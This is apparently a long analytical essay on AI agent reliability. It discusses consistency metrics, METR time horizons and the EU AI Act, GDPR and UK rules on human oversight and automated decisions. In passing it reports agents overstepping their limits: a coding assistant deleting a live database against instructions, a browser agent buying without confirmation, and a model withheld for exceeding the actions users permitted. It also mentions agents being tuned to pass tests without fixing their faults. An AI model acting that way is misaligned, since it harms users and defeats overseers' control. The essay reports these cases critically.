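One objection to studying reliability separately is that better models will be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can accurately report 100% confidence every time.

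The consistency formula supports this objection. An agent with an average success rate of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², the value it would have if it succeeded equally often on every task.

| Average success | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 54% | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

In an appendix to the paper, Rabanser and colleagues answer that the argument holds only as accuracy approaches 100%, and that current models are far from that level on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. They add that two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly, as agents A and B do, and that an accurate model may still fail when a user rewords the request.

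The table shows that accuracy starts to force consistency well before it reaches 100%, so the objection is slightly stronger than the reply suggests. Harder benchmarks are also irrelevant to an office whose applications don't get harder. The reply's point about equal accuracy is more convincing, because at a success rate of 70%, consistency can be anywhere from 0.16 to 1, and the office can't tell from the average alone how consistent its agent is. Capability also doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures. An agent that handles 10,000 applications a year with 99% success will get 100 wrong, and the harm depends heavily on whether those errors lead to a misfiled form or an eviction.

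### METR's time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best evidence that capability improves reliability comes from METR, a research organisation. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mainly software tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so it measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model takes.

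A higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. METR's figures for GPT-5, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes them, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The curve has the form:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* is the steepness of the curve. The two figures for GPT-5 imply that *s* is about 0.8. Extending the curve gives a horizon of roughly 4 minutes at 95% success and half a minute at 99%. These are extrapolations, but they show that a 50% horizon of more than two hours is little assurance to somebody who needs the agent to succeed nearly every time.

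Newer models have much longer horizons, and they fail much less often on work of a fixed length. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, reached about 4 hours at 80% success, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything longer. If the curve for Mythos Preview is as steep as GPT-5's, the model would complete about 96% of the 25-minute tasks that GPT-5 completed 80% of the time. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

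Estimates of any one model's time horizon are very uncertain, but the trend across models is better established. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. However, the estimated time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

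Tasks do not get harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If a model's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, as GPT-5's did, a small change in the success rate could move it a long way.

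An agent can reach 50% on four-hour tasks by completing each of them half the time, or by always completing half of them and never the others, and its time horizon also doesn't show which.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's original tasks were easier than most office work. Nathan Witkin's critique *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledged. A computer could score every task, none required dealing with other agents, and few had penalties for mistakes. An agent that breaks something and then repairs it may pass such a test, but at work the customer may notice the problem before it is fixed.

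METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to AI research and describes them in its title as "getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told the magazine that he was not surprised.

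Company data suggest a large gap between how AI performs on tests and at work. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google released on their staff's use of AI. He estimates that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates of this task length based on METR's trend and a general index of AI capability were 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of that gap comes from how METR measures time. Its figures reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the area might be up to ten times faster. Even divided by ten, the trend-based estimates would be three or four times too long. Naam also arrived at the 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's figure to account for unclear requests and broken tools. The companies' data are the closest thing to a field test of agents, but outsiders can't repeat the measurements, and people may give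 an agent different kinds of work as it improves.

### Models released since the study

Developers have started to publish some figures on how often their models succeed on every attempt at a task. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and said that it answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial and other analysis from spreadsheets and reports. One question was to work out from expenditure reports how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

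That figure could describe very different models. If GPT-6.2 Astra behaved like agent B, it would always answer 62.5% of the questions correctly and never the others. If it behaved like agent A, it would have a 91% chance of answering each question correctly, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. Its average must be between 62.5% and 91%. A buyer who also had the average could tell which agent it more closely resembled, and so whether to look for the questions it can't answer or to run each one several times.

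Other recent results leave plenty of room for unreliability. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, at 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If that score is a success rate, it puts almost no limit on how inconsistent the model could be. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of the six lead its index of general capability.

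Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". When he gave it one instruction to turn a small keyboard into a game console, it wrote six working games on the first attempt. This is good evidence of capability, but one attempt can't show how often the model would succeed if the task were repeated.

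The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra extremely intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and says it often takes on more than it was asked to do. This is one reviewer's impression, supported by mostly negative comments from other users. If it is right, a reliability problem that the model's makers seemed to have fixed may have returned, even though the model is very capable.

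More capable agents clearly have fewer failures of some kinds, such as miscalibrated confidence and broken rules, and they complete tasks of a given length more often. The evidence that they are also more consistent is much weaker, and few developers publish the repeated runs that would settle the question.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2025 an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database, although the user had clearly told it not to, so better wording might not have prevented the deletion. In a test that records only success or failure, this would count as one failed task, the same as putting a file in the wrong folder.

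The same year, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues cite both incidents as failures by agents that their developers had judged capable in internal tests. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents do such things, but they show that the worst failures may come from actions outside the task, which a test of the task may not cover.

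In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the actions its users had permitted. Holding it back for this reason was an exception to the general pattern, in which people delegate tasks to AI before there is enough evidence that it is reliable. But the tests were OpenAI's own, so nobody outside the company could tell how often the model exceeded its authority or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out less than two months later, does so less.

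When an automated system makes a mistake, its owner may deny responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline refused to pay it. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

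### How much reliability an agent needs

Rabanser's team would require an agent to be more reliable the more it does without a person. A programmer who reads each suggestion from a coding assistant can reject the bad ones, which helps explain why such assistants became widespread before they were dependable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. Even its usefulness as an assistant is uncertain, because the experiments on people who check automated advice suggest that a reviewer may miss many of the errors.

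The group suggests that an organisation should set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a closed trial to real work, and repeat the tests as the agent's data and tools change. It also warns that developers could tune agents to score well on the tests without fixing the faults.

An office can reduce the damage from an agent's mistakes even before it knows how often they happen. It can let an agent that handles housing applications read them and draft letters, but not delete records or send refusals. Permissions can block those actions through the agent's account whether it succeeds on 90% of its tasks or 99%. A clerk would still have to approve each refusal, but she could check the draft against the applicant's payslips before the letter was sent.

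## The EU AI Act on evidence and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, which EUR-Lex dates to 13 June 2024, legally requires some testing before use, whereas the Princeton group's advice to test AI agents before giving them real work is voluntary. The Act bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

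### Which systems are high-risk

Some systems, such as software that helps radiologists read mammograms, are high-risk because they are part of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, in this case a medical device. Others are high-risk because of what they are used for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and Annex III of the Act also covers public benefits, migration and the courts. Driverless cars come mostly under separate vehicle law.

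The Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules people have written. Robodebt divided a year's pay by 26 and Horizon added up transactions, so the Act would probably have covered neither. An institution can do great harm with a simple formula without having to provide the evidence the Act requires.

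A provider can also decide that its system is exempt because it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the provider's duties to register such a system and to document the assessment before selling the system. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. A system that profiles people, which includes predicting how well they will do a job, is never exempt. A program that converts CVs into a common format might be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not be. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification at about the same time as the Omnibus.

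### A program that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose 40 out of 400 people for interview.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. One foreseeable risk is that the program marks down people who took years off to raise children. The provider might require that equally qualified people with and without a career break reach the top 40 at rates no more than five percentage points apart. The Act doesn't specify this limit, but setting one in advance at least stops the provider from running ten tests and reporting only the most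 favourable result.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance over the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare the level of accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. There is no general threshold, and a single number for every system would make little sense because the accuracy a system needs depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does. The drawback is that the provider chooses the measure.

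The declared accuracy figure could be true and still be of little use to the chain. If its recruiters used to interview 10% of applicants, a program that rejected everybody would predict their choices with 90% accuracy. A better program could match their choices closely and still not identify the people who would do the job well. The chain knows how well its employees perform, but not how the people it turned away would have performed, just as courts don't know what jailed defendants would have done if released.

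Article 15's demand for consistency is also vague. It doesn't specify, for example, whether an agent that always fails on the same tasks performs consistently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's rules on both subjects.

### What the recruiter must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the list given by the European Commission's *Article 14*, the recruiter must be able to:

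- understand what the program can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that she may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the ranking correctly
- disregard or reverse the ranking in any particular case
- stop the program safely

Under Article 26, the supermarket chain must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement addresses a failure seen in Idaho, where Medicaid reviewers lacked both authority and expertise. The chain must also tell applicants that it uses the system, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs for at least six months.

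A recruiter with every ability Article 14 lists may still miss the worst mistakes. If she reads only the top 40 applications, she can find people the program ranked too high but not those it ranked too low. The chain could have her read 20 applications drawn at random from the other 360, without showing her their rank. If she would have interviewed four of the 20, the program is probably passing over about 70 suitable people. Article 14 does not specifically require such a sample.

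Being aware of automation bias also doesn't prevent it, as the experiments on people who check automated advice showed. The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. An inspector could confirm that the recruiter attended a course and has an override button, but would learn little from either about how many bad rankings she corrects.

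The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. The Act had required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level. The European Union justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller firms.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches half of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three-quarters. They will catch fewer if each assumes that the other has looked carefully, as happened in *LNU v. Blanche*. EU or national law can also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone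 losing their liberty.

### Who checks the provider

The provider of the ranking program checks its own compliance. It reviews its quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in an EU database. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body, as the European Union confirms in the Omnibus. Medical software goes to an outside body under the rules on medical devices.

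National authorities can later demand the documents and take a system off the market. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These penalties give providers a reason to be careful, but an authority may not look closely until somebody complains. A rejected applicant seldom knows that the program ranked her wrongly.

The Act requires evidence before use, but for most listed uses it does not require external validation. This matters because a provider's own evidence can overstate how well a system works. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in an independent test than in the company's own documents. There are practical reasons for self-assessment, though. Outside bodies would need enough experts to assess every hiring and credit program in Europe, and a provider could mislead them by choosing which documents they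 see, as Australian officials misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt. An outside test on new job or credit applications would be harder to manipulate than a document review.

### The postponement and the missing standards

The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So the supermarket chain can use the ranking program for another 16 months before these duties apply.

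The European Union says it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Keeping the original date would have raised costs sharply without making the rules work as intended. A small company would have had to guess which tests an authority might accept, and perhaps repeat them once the standards came out.

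The postponement delays the evidence about these systems but not their use. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about the delay and asked whether some duties, such as transparency, could keep their original date. And some duties don't need a technical standard. A provider can use researchers' existing methods to fix a threshold in advance, test its program and publish the result.

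The delay also increases the number of systems exempt from the rules. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies from recertifying products already in use. It also gives the provider of a poor ranking program a reason to launch by November 2027 and then avoid improving it much. The case for more time is convincing for certification paperwork, but much weaker for the duty to test and declare the result.

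The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the standards in May 2023. According to the Council of the EU, the deadline was first April 2025 and then August 2026, and delivery was projected for the second half of 2026. To save time, the two organisations decided to skip the final vote on certain drafts if the earlier consultation went well. They would then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The law firm CMS reports that critics thought it weakened the principle of consensus, and that some of the drafters expected it to do serious harm.

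The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Estonian standards body EVS describes it as one of the first parts of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must review a standard and list it in the EU's Official Journal before authorities will presume that a provider following it has met the matching legal duty. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still marked EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized" in June. Even if the Commission approves the standard, a provider could follow it perfectly and still sell a program that ranks applicants badly.

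### When a credit score is a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is older than the AI Act, limits automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI, so it could cover a formula as simple as Robodebt's. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

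A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by producing a score and leaving someone else to act on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what information it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were a trade secret. It added that the banks made the decisions.

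In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the view that SCHUFA only calculated the credit score and the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have withheld its reasoning from OQ because it took no decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

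SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied, and the German court had serious doubts about the national law SCHUFA might rely on. The CJEU also held that any law authorising such decisions must require appropriate statistical methods and measures to minimise errors. This is a reliability requirement, but again it sets no numerical threshold.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. Such facts are hard to establish, because a bank that refuses 95% of people with low scores may have refused many of them anyway based on their debts and income. Measuring the score's influence would require comparing the bank's decisions with and without it. Still, the ruling makes it harder to escape the law by putting a person at the end of the process. A recruitment website that sends scores to employers could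 be in SCHUFA's position if the employers reject nearly everyone below a certain score.

The AI Omnibus did not amend Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission separately proposed rewording it so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

### The British approach

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22. A company may now automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

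If the supermarket chain rejected applicants overnight with nobody reading their forms, it would need one of the three exceptions under EU law, but in Britain it could go ahead and provide the safeguards afterwards. One argument for the British rule is that it gives firms less reason to avoid a ban by hiring somebody just to press Accept. The new British law also counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and a firm judging this must consider how far profiling produced the result.

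The drawback is that more of the burden falls on the person affected, who has to notice the decision, understand it and object. The subpostmasters were entitled to challenge Horizon too, but the evidence they needed was in Fujitsu's logs.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), he argues as follows:

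1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors.
2. The evidence suggests that most people cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable.
4. Oversight rules therefore help governments adopt bad systems, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

Some of these policies restrict only "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does, so an agency can satisfy them with a superficial check. Others call for "meaningful" human input but offer little evidence that training or explanations will produce it. Working conditions weaken oversight further. A person quoted in *Green*, a university news item (Hindi, 2025), says overseers are often "on a tight schedule".

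Experiments support the second premise well, at least for people who review each output without new information. The third is harder to prove because it requires knowing whether an agency would have dropped the algorithm if nobody had promised oversight. Australia adopted Robodebt with little human review, but Idaho, where reviewers were powerless, fits Green's account better.

Green proposes moving the main burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

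For the ranking program, the first stage could be to take 400 past applications, move 20 strong ones to the bottom of the ranking and count how many the recruiters find. If they found two, the employer could not cite the recruiters' oversight as a safeguard. Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act require the provider to test the program, but neither Article 14 nor the rest of the Act requires anyone to run such an experiment on the people who oversee it.

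One objection to Green's proposal is that delay harms people. An agency that has to prove that its algorithm works, but not that its clerks decide well, may keep relying on the clerks even when the algorithm would do better. Testing the clerks on the same cases, with and without the algorithm, would take little extra work and would answer that objection.

### Blame and the right of appeal

Madeleine Clare Elish adds that overseers can be useful to an organisation even if they catch no errors, because they can take the blame. She calls this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the person in an automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails, as quoted in The Straits Times. If the ranking program rejects every applicant with a career break, the supermarket chain can point out that its recruiter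 had an override button, even though the recruiter may have had 30 seconds for each application.

The AI Act gives some protection to an employee who oversees an AI system and misses an error, because the Act's duties and fines fall on the provider and the employer. But it doesn't stop the employer from disciplining her. Records of how many cases she had to review, and how long she had for each, would help show whether she had a fair chance to catch the error.

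Oversight can be worthwhile even when it catches few errors. A rejected applicant needs to reach someone who can hear her objection, give a reason and change the result. Hearing her objection differs from checking every output because she brings information that neither the program nor the recruiter had. For example, she may be able to show that the program misread a foreign qualification.

Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 50 people. A recruiter who reviews every rejection and catches 20% of the errors helps ten of them. If 20 of the 50 appeal instead, and she decides 80% of those appeals correctly, she helps 16 and has far fewer files to read. If only five appeal, she helps four. The advantage of appeals depends on people knowing that they can appeal and having the evidence and energy to do it. Appeals also work better for correcting a misread certificate than for challenging a prediction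 that somebody would be a poor employee.

This defence justifies letting people appeal to a human, but not an employer's claim that having a recruiter makes a bad program safe. Appeals can also leave the program's fault uncorrected, as they did with Robodebt. If an employer loses an appeal because its program misread a qualification, it should have to search for everyone else with the same qualification, including those who never complained.
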